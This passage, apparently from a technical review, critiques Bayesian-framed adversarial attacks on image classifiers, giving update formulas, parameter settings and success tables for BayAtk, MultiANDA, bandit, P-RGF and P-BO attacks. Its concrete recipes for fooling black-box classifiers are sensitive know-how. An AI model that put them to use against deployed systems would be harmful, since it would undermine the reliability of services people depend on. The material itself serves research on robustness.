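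They also argue formally that the part of the surrogate's gradient due to shared features aligns better with the target's gradient than the part due to a model-specific feature. The key inequality in their proof is backwards, but the conclusion holds if both networks respond to the shared features in the same direction. That conclusion is also nearly true by definition, because a model-specific feature is one that the target hardly uses.

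Under their strict definition, a prior promotes transfer if it directs the attack solely at cross-model features. Because an attacker can't apply this definition without knowing which features the target uses, the relaxed version covers any prior that leads the attack to disrupt a broader range of features in a more balanced way. The balanced direction in the three-weight example fits the relaxed version.

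### How the attack works

Fan and colleagues first propose a pixel-level removal prior, which sets one randomly chosen pixel value to zero. Write $z = x+\delta$ for the attacked image, $K$ for the number of pixel values, and $m_l$ for a mask that is 0 at position $l$ and 1 everywhere else. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two images value by value. Averaging the surrogate's probability over all the masks gives, to first order,

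$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{l=1}^{K} p(y \mid z \odot m_l) \;\approx\; p(y \mid z) \;-\; \frac{1}{K}\, z^\top \nabla_z\, p(y \mid z)$$

They interpret the last term as counteracting the attack's concentration on a few features, because it is larger for features with larger gradients. On this basis they claim as a theorem that removing pixels promotes transfer.

Because the term shrinks as $K$ grows, BayAtk replaces single pixel values with regions. Its region-based soft removal prior divides the image into a 14×14 grid, picks one of the 196 cells and multiplies everything in it by a random number between 0 and 1. BayAtk masks both the photograph and the perturbation, whereas MaskBlock masks the photograph and then adds the perturbation. The attack on each BayAtk copy therefore depends mostly on the part of the perturbation outside the chosen cell.

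The full attack starts from a random perturbation within the budget. At each step it draws $Q = 20$ masks and updates the perturbation by

$$\delta \;\leftarrow\; \mathrm{Clip}_{\varepsilon}\Big\{\delta - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\Big(\nabla_\delta\, \frac{1}{Q}\sum_{i=1}^{Q} w_i\; p\big(y \mid (x+\delta)\odot m_i\big)\Big)\Big\}$$

The weight $w_i$ is the probability that the surrogate currently assigns to the correct label on copy $i$. The attack treats this weight as a constant when it computes the gradient. Fan and colleagues reason that a copy the surrogate classifies confidently has kept more of the image's features and so should get more weight.

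This weighting also changes how the copies combine. The gradient of a probability is $p$ times the gradient of its logarithm, so compared with an attack on the cross-entropy loss, BayAtk weights each copy by $p^2$. The copies it hasn't yet fooled therefore get the most weight. A copy on which the correct label still has probability 0.8 gets four times the weight of one on which that probability is 0.4.

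### Results on ordinary convolutional networks

Fan and colleagues tested BayAtk on 1,000 ImageNet images that the tested networks classified well, using ε = 16/255 and ten steps. The table shows the percentage of examples crafted on Inception-v3 that fooled each of five other convolutional networks. PAM is another augmentation attack, which alters the image along several paths at once.

| Target | DI | MI | PAM | BSR | BayAtk |
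|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v4 | 48.1 | 50.3 | 74.8 | 94.3 | 97.0 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 37.4 | 46.6 | 75.0 | 92.9 | 95.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 37.7 | 45.0 | 67.6 | 91.5 | 95.6 |
| ResNet-101 | 32.0 | 40.7 | 68.9 | 85.5 | 89.7 |
| ResNet-152 | 30.2 | 39.6 | 62.6 | 88.7 | 92.4 |

BayAtk has an average success rate of 94.0%, compared with 90.6% for BSR. The lead is small but consistent. Across four surrogates, BayAtk had the highest success rate on 19 of 20 pairs of networks and fell 0.1 points short on the other. It also led BSR by about 4 points on three CIFAR-10 networks. But most of the progress since DI came from attacks with no Bayesian derivation, such as BSR, which improved on DI by 53 points by altering the image more drastically.

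With 20 copies at each of ten steps, BayAtk computes 200 gradients per image, compared with ten for plain I-FGSM. On one consumer graphics card, attacking 64 images took about 99 seconds with a ResNet-152 surrogate. Switching to the much smaller ResNet-18 and halving the number of steps cut the time to about 5 seconds but lowered the success rate on Inception-v4 from about 92% to 85%.

BayAtk was far less successful at making the target model output a particular wrong label. For a targeted attack, it lowers the total probability of all labels except the chosen one. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, 4.1% to 4.6% of the examples produced the chosen label on the other five networks, compared with 2.1% to 3.3% for BSR. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, BayAtk's rates rose to 11.9% to 19.8%.

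Fan and colleagues attribute the low rates mainly to the small number of steps. They then used 500 steps, a loss based on the network's raw score for the chosen label, and an ensemble of ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and VGG-16. The best result was 29.8%, on Inception-v3. At the same perturbation budget, Springer and colleagues had reached 52.5% to 84.0% on four convolutional targets with one slightly robust ResNet-50 and 300 steps. The targets and images differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that for targeted attacks the choice of surrogate matters more than masking the image. Spreading the disruption across more of the image's features may be enough to remove the correct label, but it doesn't obviously help to build up another label's features.

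### Does the derivation explain the results?

BayAtk's derivation minimises the product of likelihood and prior, whereas maximum a posteriori estimation maximises it. If $p(x+\delta \mid \theta_S)$ were a real prior probability, the attack could lower the product by moving towards images that are improbable under the prior, even if those images fooled no model.

The published method avoids this problem only because it never multiplies the likelihood by the prior. Fan and colleagues define the prior as $p(x) = x \odot m_l$, which is a masked image, not a probability. They then equate the product of likelihood and prior with the average likelihood over masked images. These are different quantities, and the algorithm uses only the average. BayAtk computes no posterior. Like DI, SIM, Admix and BSR, it is a form of input augmentation, though it alters the image and weights the copies in unusual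 ways.

The claim about balance has another problem. Fan and colleagues assume that features don't overlap, and suggest treating each region of the image as a feature. On that assumption, the first step of I-FGSM is already balanced, because a sign step changes every pixel value by the same amount, however much the surrogate relies on that region. An imbalance could arise later if the signs in some regions keep flipping from step to step, but the derivation doesn't cover this.

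They do report evidence that BayAtk's perturbations are more even. They added up the changes within each of the 196 cells and took the standard deviation of the sums, so a lower score means a more even perturbation. Averaged over 100 images, I-FGSM scored between 0.560 and 0.615 on three surrogates, and BayAtk between 0.282 and 0.322. They don't say whether they ignored the sign of each change. If they kept the signs, brightened and darkened pixels would cancel, and a heavily altered cell could have the same sum as an untouched one. The comparison also can't establish that evenness causes transfer, since the two attacks differ in several other ways.

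The most informative evidence is the ablation, in which Fan and colleagues added the components one at a time with Inception-v3 as the surrogate.

| Attack | Inception-v4 (%) | ResNet-50 (%) | ResNet-101 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 21.7 | 15.2 | 13.4 |
| One pixel value removed from each copy | 54.5 | 44.8 | 42.2 |
| One grid cell removed | 90.7 | 88.2 | 83.5 |
| One grid cell scaled at random | 95.8 | 94.4 | 88.2 |
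| Scaled, with confidence weighting | 97.0 | 95.6 | 89.7 |

Pixel removal more than doubled the success rate on all three targets, but the theorem can't account for a rise of 33 points. A colour image 299 pixels on a side, the usual input size for Inception-v3, has $K = 268{,}203$ pixel values, so the counteracting term carries a factor of about 4 in a million. Part of this correction has no effect. If the network were linear, averaging over the masks would multiply every entry of the gradient by $1 - 1/K$, which would not change the sign step. Only the network's curvature can flip a sign, and with such a small factor it could do so only where the gradient was already almost zero. The attack also samples very few masks, removing at most 200 pixel values over the whole run with 20 copies and ten steps.

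Two other results conflict with the theory. Scaling a cell by a random number between 0 and 1 removes half of it on average, so the counteracting term is only half as strong as when the attack removes the whole cell. The success rate went up, not down. Fan and colleagues also varied the grid, and the success rate on Inception-v4 hardly moved:

| Grid | Number of cells | Success rate on Inception-v4 (%) |
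|---|---|---|
| 7×7 | 49 | 95.8 |
| 14×14 | 196 | 97.0 |
| 28×28 | 784 | 96.5 |
| 56×56 | 3,136 | 94.6 |

The counteracting term is 64 times weaker on the finest grid than on the coarsest, but the success rate is only 1.2 points lower. On the finest grid, each copy differs from the original in a single square about five pixels wide. Surprisingly, this small change raises I-FGSM's success rate from 21.7% to 94.6%, while DI, which resizes and pads the whole image, raises it to 48.1%.

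The first row of the ablation may differ from the rest in more than the masks. BayAtk's algorithm differs from I-FGSM in at least two other ways, and Fan and colleagues don't report whether the pixel-removal run included them. One is the loss, which probably explains little. BayAtk lowers the probability of the correct label directly, but for a single image this gives the same sign step as raising the cross-entropy. The two losses differ only in how they weight the copies, and copies that are missing one pixel value should all get nearly the same weight.

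The other difference is the random start. In the MaskBlock trial, with DenseNet-121 as the surrogate, I-FGSM fooled GoogLeNet 64.9% of the time, and PGD, which adds a random start, fooled it 70.9% of the time. That 6-point gain is much smaller than the 33-point jump, but it comes from a different pair of networks, so the source of the jump is unclear. A run with the random start, the same loss and 20 unmasked copies would show how much the masks contribute.

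BayAtk's measured success rates still show that it transfers well between these networks, but the published argument doesn't explain why, and those rates aren't evidence that a Bayesian prior helped.

### The claim to be the first Bayesian treatment

Fan and colleagues describe BayAtk as the first use of the Bayesian approach to study transfer, but their reference list omits two earlier examples. Gubri and colleagues used a posterior over the surrogate's weights in November 2020, almost two years before the first version of MaskBlock. Li and colleagues followed in February 2023, after MaskBlock but well before the version that contains BayAtk.

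A narrower claim may be defensible. The earlier work put the distribution on the weights, and MaskBlock put it on the image before Li and colleagues did in July 2023. But the weight-based methods better fit the word "Bayesian", despite doubts about whether their distributions are accurate posteriors, because cSGLD and SWAG both estimate a distribution from the training data, while BayAtk's masks don't depend on the data. Gubri and colleagues found that sampling weights improved transfer more than the earlier techniques that attackers apply while crafting an example, though an attacker can use both.

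### MultiANDA: a distribution fitted to the attack's own gradients

Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Transferable Adversarial Attacks via Ensembled Asymptotically Normal Distribution Learning*, put the distribution on the perturbation and estimate it from the attack as it runs. They apply the idea behind SWAG to the search for a perturbation. In SWAG, random batches keep SGD moving around a solution, and this movement approximates a Gaussian posterior.

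I-FGSM has no randomness to produce such a distribution, so they add some. At step $t$, their basic attack, ANDA, makes $n$ randomly shifted copies of the current image and computes a gradient $g_i^{(t)}$ on each. It then updates a running average of all the gradients so far and steps along the sign of that average:

$$\bar{g}_{t+1} = \frac{t\,n\,\bar{g}_t + \sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i^{(t)}}{(t+1)\,n}, \qquad x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\big\{x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\bar{g}_{t+1})\big\}$$

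The attack also stores each gradient's deviation from the running average. If $D$ is the matrix whose columns are these deviations and the attack takes $\tau$ steps, the estimated covariance is $DD^\top/(n\tau - 1)$. The average and the covariance define a Gaussian. MultiANDA runs the attack several times from slightly different random starting points and averages the results. Fang and colleagues describe this as approximating a mixture of Gaussians.

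Unlike BayAtk's masks, this distribution depends on the surrogate and the image. But the conditions for treating it as a posterior don't fit the attack well. The theory applies to a search that stays near an optimum, while a ten-step attack moves from the original image towards the edge of the budget throughout its run. Fang and colleagues answer that even a single FGSM step is often effective, so the early steps may already be close to an optimum.

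Fang and colleagues support the Gaussian assumption with plots of 300 steps for three images, made with t-SNE, which reduces high-dimensional data to two dimensions. The points form rounded clouds, but t-SNE distorts distances, so the plots can't confirm that the original distribution is Gaussian. They also noticed that the gradients became noisier as the attack went on, whereas in a settled distribution the noise would stay about the same.

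The trials compared the attacks with ten rivals on 1,000 ImageNet images. The table shows each attack's average success rate on four networks other than the surrogate.

| Surrogate | I-FGSM | MI | Best of the ten rivals | ANDA | MultiANDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 21.5 | 43.2 | 79.6 | 77.1 | 79.6 |
| ResNet-50 | 40.4 | 65.1 | 87.4 | 94.5 | 95.2 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 30.1 | 54.3 | 77.7 | 86.5 | 87.7 |
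| VGG-19 | 16.5 | 36.0 | 53.8 | 64.1 | 65.9 |

With three of the surrogates, MultiANDA clearly beat all its rivals. With Inception-v3, it tied with FIA, which disrupts important features in the network's middle layers. With ResNet-50, 863 of MultiANDA's 1,000 examples fooled all six of the other ordinary networks, compared with 517 for VMI-FGSM, a momentum attack that also tries to reduce the gradient's variance.

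The mixture of Gaussians contributed little to these results. Running the attack several times instead of once added between 0.7 and 2.5 points on average. The covariance contributed nothing, because Fang and colleagues used the final image $x_\tau$ in these trials, and it depends only on the running average. In effect, ANDA is a momentum attack that weights all past gradients equally and computes each one on shifted copies. It did much better than both momentum alone and TIM, an earlier attack based on shifted images, which averaged 40.6% from Inception-v3. The main comparison doesn't include ordinary momentum with the same number of shifted copies, so it doesn't show how much equal weighting helped.

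The covariance can't help much here because an attacker who is unsure of the target's gradient $g_T$ gets the largest expected first-order effect by attacking its average, as in the three-weight example. Under a per-pixel budget, the best perturbation is $\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\mathbb{E}[g_T])$, which depends only on the mean. The covariance would matter to an attacker who wanted the best chance of crossing the target's margin, but none of these attacks uses it that way. A distribution over the image, the weights or the perturbation helps to the extent that it gives a better estimate of the average gradient's signs.

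Fang and colleagues used the covariance to generate 20 adversarial examples for each photograph, and these fooled other networks about as often as the single example did. However, the 20 examples share every step of the attack except the last, so with ten steps, any two can differ by at most a fifth of ε in any pixel value. Their similar success rates are therefore weak evidence that the Gaussian describes the full range of successful perturbations.

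Fang and colleagues also observe that their perturbations concentrate more on the main object than VMI-FGSM's do, whereas Fan and colleagues credit BayAtk's success to more evenly spread perturbations. Both observations may be correct, since the two groups used different baselines. But it is hard to treat evenness as the general cause of transfer if a more concentrated perturbation also transfers well.

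A later paper, *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks by an Input Transpose* (2025), provides a partial check by including MultiANDA in its trials. The table compares the success rates of three attacks transferred from Inception-v3 to Inception-ResNet-v2.

| Attack | Fang and colleagues (%) | *Input Transpose* (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DI | 31.4 | 57.8 |
| SIM | 35.9 | 72.8 |
| MultiANDA | 84.5 | 84.4 |

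MultiANDA's result is almost the same in the later trials, but the older augmentation attacks did far better, probably because the settings were different. MultiANDA's lead over SIM shrank from 49 points to 12. BayAtk's trials give a third figure for DI on the same pair of networks, 37.4%. BayAtk scored higher on this pair than MultiANDA, 95.3% to 84.5%, but neither paper tests the other's attack. Because the baseline results vary so much between trials, the gap could partly reflect how each group set up its trial.

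## Query experiments with a prior on the target's gradient

An attacker who can query the target and read its output probabilities can adjust the perturbation during the attack, so the surrogate's gradient only has to be a useful first guess.

In the three-weight example, the surrogate's weights were (3, 1, 1) and the target's were (0, 1, 1). Suppose the attacker starts with (3, 1, 1) as a guess and submits an input that differs from the original only in its first value. The target's output doesn't change, so the attacker replaces the 3 with a 0 and now has the target's exact weights. Without a surrogate, the attacker would have to test all three values.

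### What a query reveals about the gradient

A photograph has too many values to test one by one. The attacker can instead pick a direction $u$ of length 1, move the image a small distance σ along it, and compare the target's loss before and after:

$$u^\top g_T \approx \frac{J(\theta_T, x+\sigma u, y) - J(\theta_T, x, y)}{\sigma}$$

This gives the slope of the loss in that direction. The attacker calculates the loss from the probability that the target assigns to the correct label, so the methods below don't work if the target returns only its top label.

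Testing every pixel value separately would give the whole gradient. For Inception-v3, whose inputs have 268,203 values, that takes 268,204 queries, and I-FGSM needs a new gradient at every step. The random gradient-free method (RGF) tests $q$ random directions $u_i$ instead and averages them, each multiplied by its slope $s_i$:

$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{q}\sum_{i=1}^{q} s_i\, u_i$$

The squared cosine between the estimate $\hat{g}$ and the true gradient is the share of the gradient's squared length that the estimate captures. With $q$ random orthogonal directions, this share averages $q/n$, where $n$ is the number of pixel values. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 pixel values, so 50 directions capture about 0.03% on average, which corresponds to a cosine of about 0.018.

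A surrogate gradient with a cosine of 0.1 to the target's gradient captures 1% of that gradient's squared norm. An attacker would need about 1,500 random directions to capture as much, but can compute the surrogate gradient without querying the target. Most surrogates are probably less useful. Liu and colleagues measured average cosines of 0.01 to 0.04 between ImageNet networks, and a gradient in that range captures only as much as about 15 to 240 random directions.

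These shares are tiny, but an attack can succeed with a very poor estimate of the gradient. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018), in *Prior Convictions*, tested this with a single FGSM step at ε = 0.05, about 13 brightness levels. They gave a random 20% of the pixel values the correct sign and chose the other signs at random, so about 60% of all signs were right. The step fooled the classifier on more than 60% of 1,000 ImageNet images. A white-box attack at this budget has far more effect than it needs, so a small fraction of that effect is often enough.

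### Bandits with time and smoothness priors

Choosing the directions carefully doesn't help if the attacker knows nothing about the gradient. If the gradient is equally likely to point in any direction, measuring the slope along any 50 directions reveals $50/n$ of it on average.

Ilyas and colleagues make a related argument about natural evolution strategies (NES), a variant of RGF that tests each random direction both forwards and backwards. They prove a limit on how much worse NES can be than least squares, which they show is optimal when the attacker has no prior information. The limit is too loose to be useful at realistic sizes. For 100 queries on an ImageNet-sized image, it allows a gap of 1.25 times the gradient's squared length, although the gap can never exceed the squared length itself. Their conclusion that NES nearly matches least squares still holds, because random directions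 in so many dimensions are almost orthogonal.

An attack can do better by using two facts about the gradients of image classifiers. The first is that the gradient changes slowly during an attack. Between consecutive steps of an NES attack, the target's gradients typically had a cosine similarity of about 0.9, so the last estimate is a good starting point for the next one.

The second is that neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradients. The attacker can therefore divide the image into square tiles and estimate one value per colour channel in each tile. Tiles six pixels wide reduce the number of unknowns by a factor of 36, but they lose detail. Together, these effects multiply the share of the gradient captured by 36 times the square of the cosine between the tiled gradient and the true one, so tiling helps if that cosine is more than 1/6.

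Their attack treats gradient estimation as a bandit problem, in which a player learns the payoff of the action taken but not of the alternatives. It keeps a running guess $v$ at the gradient, starting from zero. In each round it draws a random direction $u$ and queries the target twice, once with a little of $u$ added to the guess and once with the same amount subtracted:

$$v \;\leftarrow\; v + \eta\,\frac{J\big(\theta_T, x+\rho(v+\delta u), y\big) - J\big(\theta_T, x+\rho(v-\delta u), y\big)}{\rho\,\delta}\;u$$

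Here ρ and δ set the size of the test steps, and η sets the size of the update. If adding $u$ gives the higher loss, the guess moves towards $u$. (The published pseudocode reverses the sign of this difference, which would move the guess away from the gradient.) The attack then moves the image along $v$ and keeps the guess for the next round. With a per-pixel budget, a different update rule keeps every entry of $v$ between −1 and 1.

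Ilyas and colleagues tested the attack on 10,000 ImageNet images with a limit of 10,000 queries per image. The table gives the results for Inception-v3 with a cap on how much each pixel could change.

| Attack | Average queries when successful | Failures (%) | Average queries on images where NES succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 1,735 | 22.2 | 1,735 |
| Bandits, time prior | 1,781 | 11.6 | 1,214 |
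| Bandits, both priors | 1,117 | 4.6 | 703 |

On the images where NES succeeds, the time prior saved 30% of the queries. The first column doesn't show this saving because the bandit attack's average there includes difficult images on which NES fails. Under a Euclidean budget, both priors together cut failures from 34.4% to 15.5%, and cut queries on the images where NES succeeds from 2,938 to 999. The paper's text reports up to six times fewer failures and five times fewer queries, but the largest reductions in its table are 4.8 and 2.9 times.

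Ilyas and colleagues use the word "prior" loosely. Their guess at the gradient is a single vector with no probability attached, and they update it with a gradient step, so the attack never applies Bayes' rule. The attack also uses no surrogate model, which avoids errors from a poor surrogate. Later queries can correct an outdated guess, but they can't recover gradient detail finer than a tile. On VGG-16 under a Euclidean budget, the attack with both priors had a failure rate of 17.2%, compared with 11.6% for NES. Tiling may not be the cause, since Ilyas and colleagues had tuned the settings on a different model, Inception-v3.

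### Weighting the surrogate's gradient by its alignment

Cheng, Dong and colleagues (2019) return to using a surrogate model in *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior*. Their prior-guided random gradient-free method (P-RGF) uses queries to estimate how well the surrogate's gradient matches the target's, then adjusts how heavily it relies on the surrogate's gradient.

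Let $v$ now be the surrogate's gradient, scaled to length 1. Its cosine with the target's gradient is

$$\alpha = \frac{v^\top g_T}{\|g_T\|}$$

One query along $v$ gives the numerator. For the denominator, the attack tests ten random directions. Each captures $1/n$ of the gradient's squared length on average, so

$$\|g_T\| \approx \sqrt{\frac{n}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} s_i^2}$$

With ten slopes, this estimate is typically off by about 22%. The attack repeats it only every tenth step because the gradient's length changes slowly. If α is negative, the attack reverses $v$, because a surrogate that reliably points the wrong way is just as informative.

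The attack then builds its test directions from the surrogate's gradient and a random unit vector $r_i$ at right angles to it:

$$u_i = \sqrt{\lambda}\; v + \sqrt{1-\lambda}\; r_i$$

At λ = 0 the attack ignores the surrogate's direction, and at λ = 1 it uses nothing else. Cheng and colleagues derive the value that minimises the expected squared error of the estimate, after rescaling it to the best length:

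$$\lambda^* = \frac{(1-\alpha^2)\big(\alpha^2(n+2q-2)-1\big)}{2\alpha^2 nq - \alpha^4 n(n+2q-2) - 1}$$

This formula applies when $\alpha^2$ lies between $\frac{1}{n+2q-2}$ and $\frac{2q-1}{n+2q-2}$. The best value is 0 below that range and 1 above it. For a 224×224 colour image and $q = 50$, the formula gives the following weights.

| Cosine α | Weight λ* |
|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.011 |
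| 0.02 | 0.025 |
| 0.025 | 0.17 |
| 0.026 or more | 1 |

When λ* is 1, the attack uses the surrogate's gradient unchanged and saves the 50 queries. This happens once the cosine reaches only 0.026, because 50 random directions add so little. The average cosines that Liu and colleagues measured lie on both sides of this cut-off, so the attack probably alternates between relying on the surrogate and doing its own search.

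Cheng and colleagues used ResNet-152 as the surrogate on 1,000 ImageNet images, with a limit of 10,000 queries. They limited the Euclidean size of the perturbation to a root-mean-square change of about 8 brightness steps. The table shows the average number of queries per successful attack, from the NeurIPS version of their paper. Every attack in the table succeeded on at least 94.9% of images.

| Attack | Inception-v3 | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
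|---|---|---|---|
| RGF, no prior | 1,309 | 935 | 809 |
| P-RGF, λ fixed at 0.5 | 1,119 | 1,075 | 990 |
| P-RGF, λ fixed at 0.05 | 1,021 | 888 | 790 |
| P-RGF, λ* | 745 | 521 | 452 |
| RGF with tiling | 910 | 464 | 521 |
| P-RGF, λ*, with tiling | 649 | 370 | 352 |
| Bandits, both priors | 874 | 278 | 512 |

The surrogate's gradient saved over 40% of the queries on all three targets when the attack adjusted the gradient's weight. With the weight fixed at 0.5, the gradient made the attack slower than plain RGF on VGG-16 and ResNet-50. Tiling needs no surrogate, and on VGG-16 it saved more queries than the surrogate's gradient did.

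The preprint of the same paper gives lower query counts for VGG-16 and ResNet-50: 331 and 265 for P-RGF with λ*, and 749 and 673 for plain RGF. The difference affects the ranking on VGG-16, where P-RGF with tiling took 250 queries in the preprint and 370 in the NeurIPS version, compared with 278 for the bandit attack. The bandit attack also succeeded less often on VGG-16, 94.9% of the time compared with 99.7%, so its average may leave out some of the hardest images.

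P-RGF limits the damage from a misleading surrogate by measuring α during the attack. This takes about two queries per step, compared with 50 for a gradient estimate. The measurement must be repeated because the surrogate's gradient became less useful as the attack progressed, and the average λ* fell too. In a per-pixel trial on Inception-v3, fixing λ at 0.5 lowered the success rate from plain RGF's 94.4% to 85.4%. With λ*, the rate was 93.8%, and the attack took 979 queries instead of 1,565.

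Cheng and colleagues also tried a simpler method. It estimates the gradient from plain random directions, then averages the result with the surrogate's gradient, which is weighted by its estimated cosine with the target's gradient. In the preprint's Euclidean trials, this method's query counts were within 6% of P-RGF's on all three targets. The adaptive weight therefore seems to matter more than exactly how the surrogate's gradient enters the estimate.

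P-RGF doesn't use Bayes' rule either. Its formula gives the best estimator for a known α, and it plugs in a single estimate of α as though that were the true value. A Bayesian version would start with a distribution over the target's gradient, centred on a multiple of $v$, and update it with each slope.

### Bayesian optimisation

Bayesian optimisation puts a prior on the target's loss as a function of the image and updates it using Bayes' rule. The usual prior is a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of points have a joint Gaussian distribution. Its mean function $m(x)$ gives the expected loss at each image. Its kernel $k(x, x')$ gives the covariance between the losses at two images, which is high when the images are close together.

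After some queries, Bayes' rule gives a Gaussian posterior for the loss at any other image, with mean and variance

$$\mu(x) = m(x) + \mathbf{k}(x)^\top \mathbf{K}^{-1}(\mathbf{y}-\mathbf{m}), \qquad \sigma^2(x) = k(x,x) - \mathbf{k}(x)^\top \mathbf{K}^{-1}\mathbf{k}(x)$$

The vector $\mathbf{y}$ holds the observed losses, and $\mathbf{m}$ holds the losses the prior predicted for the same images. The matrix $\mathbf{K}$ holds the covariances among the queried images, and $\mathbf{k}(x)$ holds their covariances with $x$.

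Suppose the attacker expects a loss of 2 at image A and 3 at image B, with a variance of 1 for each and a covariance of 0.5. A query at A returns 1.2, which is 0.8 below the prediction. The expected loss at B then falls by half that amount, to 2.6, and the variance there falls to 0.75.

To choose the next query, the attacker looks for the image within the budget that maximises $\mu(x) + \beta\sigma(x)$. This favours images whose predicted loss is high or still uncertain. The search runs on the attacker's own computer and uses no queries.

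Earlier attacks of this kind usually set the mean function to zero, which ignores any surrogate. *Black-Box Bayesian Adversarial Attack with Transferable Priors* (Zhang and colleagues, 2024) combines Bayesian optimisation with a transfer-based attack in a method called BO-ATP, which searches a space with far fewer dimensions than the image. Zhang and colleagues claim high success rates within 1,000 queries for both targeted and untargeted attacks, and dozens of times the query efficiency of earlier methods. A ratio that large depends heavily on which methods are compared. They also use "prior information" to mean what the attack has learned from its previous queries, which in Bayesian terms is data.

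Cheng, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Black-box Adversarial Attacks via Bayesian Optimization Guided by a Function Prior*, model the target's loss $J_T$ as a Gaussian process whose prior mean is the surrogate's loss $J_S$. Their method, P-BO, therefore only has to learn the difference between the two losses. If the losses were identical, the Gaussian process would predict the target's loss perfectly before the first query.

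Their theorem limits the total regret after $N$ queries, where the regret of a query is how far its loss falls short of the highest loss within the budget:

$$R_N \le \|J_T - J_S\|_k \sqrt{\frac{8\,N\,\gamma_N}{\log(1+s^{-2})}}$$

The norm $\|\cdot\|_k$ is larger for functions that are large or vary quickly, as measured by the kernel. The term $\gamma_N$ depends on the kernel, the budget and the number of queries, and $s^2$ is a small noise variance that the proof requires. Without a surrogate, $\|J_T\|_k$ replaces $\|J_T - J_S\|_k$. The surrogate therefore improves the guarantee only if its loss is closer to the target's loss in this norm than the zero function is.

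This condition is hard to meet. For two linear functions with gradients of equal length, it requires the cosine between the gradients to exceed 0.5. Cheng and colleagues therefore multiply the surrogate's loss by a coefficient λ, which plays a similar role to the weight in P-RGF. With the best λ, the norm is never larger than it would be without a surrogate.

The best λ depends on the unknown $J_T$, so P-BO chooses the value under which the losses observed so far are most probable. If the kernel is fixed, this is

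$$\lambda = \frac{\mathbf{y}'^\top \mathbf{K}^{-1}\mathbf{y}}{\mathbf{y}'^\top \mathbf{K}^{-1}\mathbf{y}'}$$

where $\mathbf{y}'$ holds the surrogate's losses at the queried images. The formula is a regression of the target's losses on the surrogate's. P-BO therefore applies Bayes' rule to the loss but maximum likelihood to λ. If the surrogate's losses don't predict the target's, λ falls towards zero and the method becomes ordinary Bayesian optimisation. However, λ is the same everywhere, so a surrogate that is accurate for some perturbations and misleading for others gets one compromise weight.

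The guarantee doesn't quite cover the attack Cheng and colleagues ran. The theorem sets β to the norm of the difference between the two losses, but the attacker doesn't know that norm, and the experiments use β = 3 instead.

### What the function prior added

Cheng and colleagues tested P-BO with a limit of 1,000 queries per image. The surrogate was a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-152 on ImageNet. Each cell gives the success rate and the average number of queries per success.

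| Attack | ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | Inception-v3, ImageNet | MobileNet-v2, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| RGF | 86.9%, 232 | 54.5%, 260 | 65.2%, 206 |
| P-RGF | 98.4%, 55 | 72.9%, 186 | 84.9%, 159 |
| Bayesian optimisation, no surrogate | 99.6%, 83 | 89.2%, 169 | 97.8%, 133 |
| P-BO, λ fixed at 1 | 99.9%, 16 | 60.8%, 186 | 78.7%, 136 |
| P-BO, fitted λ | 100.0%, 15 | 91.4%, 115 | 98.7%, 95 |

On ImageNet, relying fully on the surrogate lowered the success rate by 28 points against Inception-v3 and 19 against MobileNet-v2. Fitting λ removed this drop and gave a modest gain over using no surrogate, because it reduced reliance on the surrogate where the surrogate's loss was a poorer guide. By the fifth round, λ averaged about 0.8 on CIFAR-10 and 0.4 on ImageNet.

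Much of P-BO's success on CIFAR-10 comes from ordinary transfer. It begins with ten random queries and its median query count was 11, so in at least half of the successful attacks, the first image it chose with the surrogate's help already fooled the target. A transfer attack from the same surrogate might have succeeded in one query in many of these cases, but the main comparison doesn't include this baseline.

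Queries made a much larger difference to targeted attacks, which rarely transfer from an ordinary surrogate. In 900 targeted trials on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-50, P-BO produced the chosen label 98.7% of the time, with an average of 34 queries. Bayesian optimisation without a surrogate succeeded in 82.7% of trials with an average of 223 queries, and P-RGF in 72.2% with 184.

Searching fewer dimensions helped Bayesian optimisation on Inception-v3 about as much as the surrogate did. Without a surrogate, it raised the success rate from 89.2% to 94.1% and cut the average number of queries from 169 to 104. Adding the surrogate as well brought the success rate to 94.4% and the average to 81. On MobileNet-v2, Square Attack, which uses random search and no surrogate, matched P-BO's average of 95 queries and had a lower median (17 versus 54), but its success rate was 0.9 percentage points lower.

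Cheng and colleagues conclude that the surrogate's whole loss function is a better prior than its gradient, because a gradient describes the loss only near one image. The comparison between P-BO and P-RGF doesn't isolate the effect of the prior, because Bayesian optimisation beat P-RGF on ImageNet even without a surrogate. On Inception-v3, the two priors reduced queries by similar shares relative to their own baselines, 28% for the gradient in P-RGF and 32% for the loss function in P-BO. The gradient also raised the success rate by 18 percentage points, compared with 2 for the loss function, although P-BO's baseline had less room to improve.

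A fairer test would compare both kinds of information using the same search method. Even then, the better kind may depend on the method chosen. Ntais and Avgerinos (2026) conclude from their evaluation in *PriSM* that different types of surrogate information need different strategies to exploit them.

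## Tests against defended models and vision transformers

Most of the transfer rates so far come from attacks on ordinary convolutional networks. An operator who expects adversarial examples can train the target to resist them, clean up each image before classifying it, or classify many noisy copies of the image and take a vote. These defences all reduce transfer, but by very different amounts.

### How the defences interfere

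Adversarial training replaces each training image with the worst version of it within a budget:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} J(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

To first order, the inner maximum in adversarial training is $J(\theta,x,y)+\varepsilon\sum_j|g_j|$, where $g_j$ are the entries of the input gradient. The second term is the increase in loss from a white-box sign step. Training therefore shrinks the target's gradient, which weakens every small perturbation, including transferred ones.

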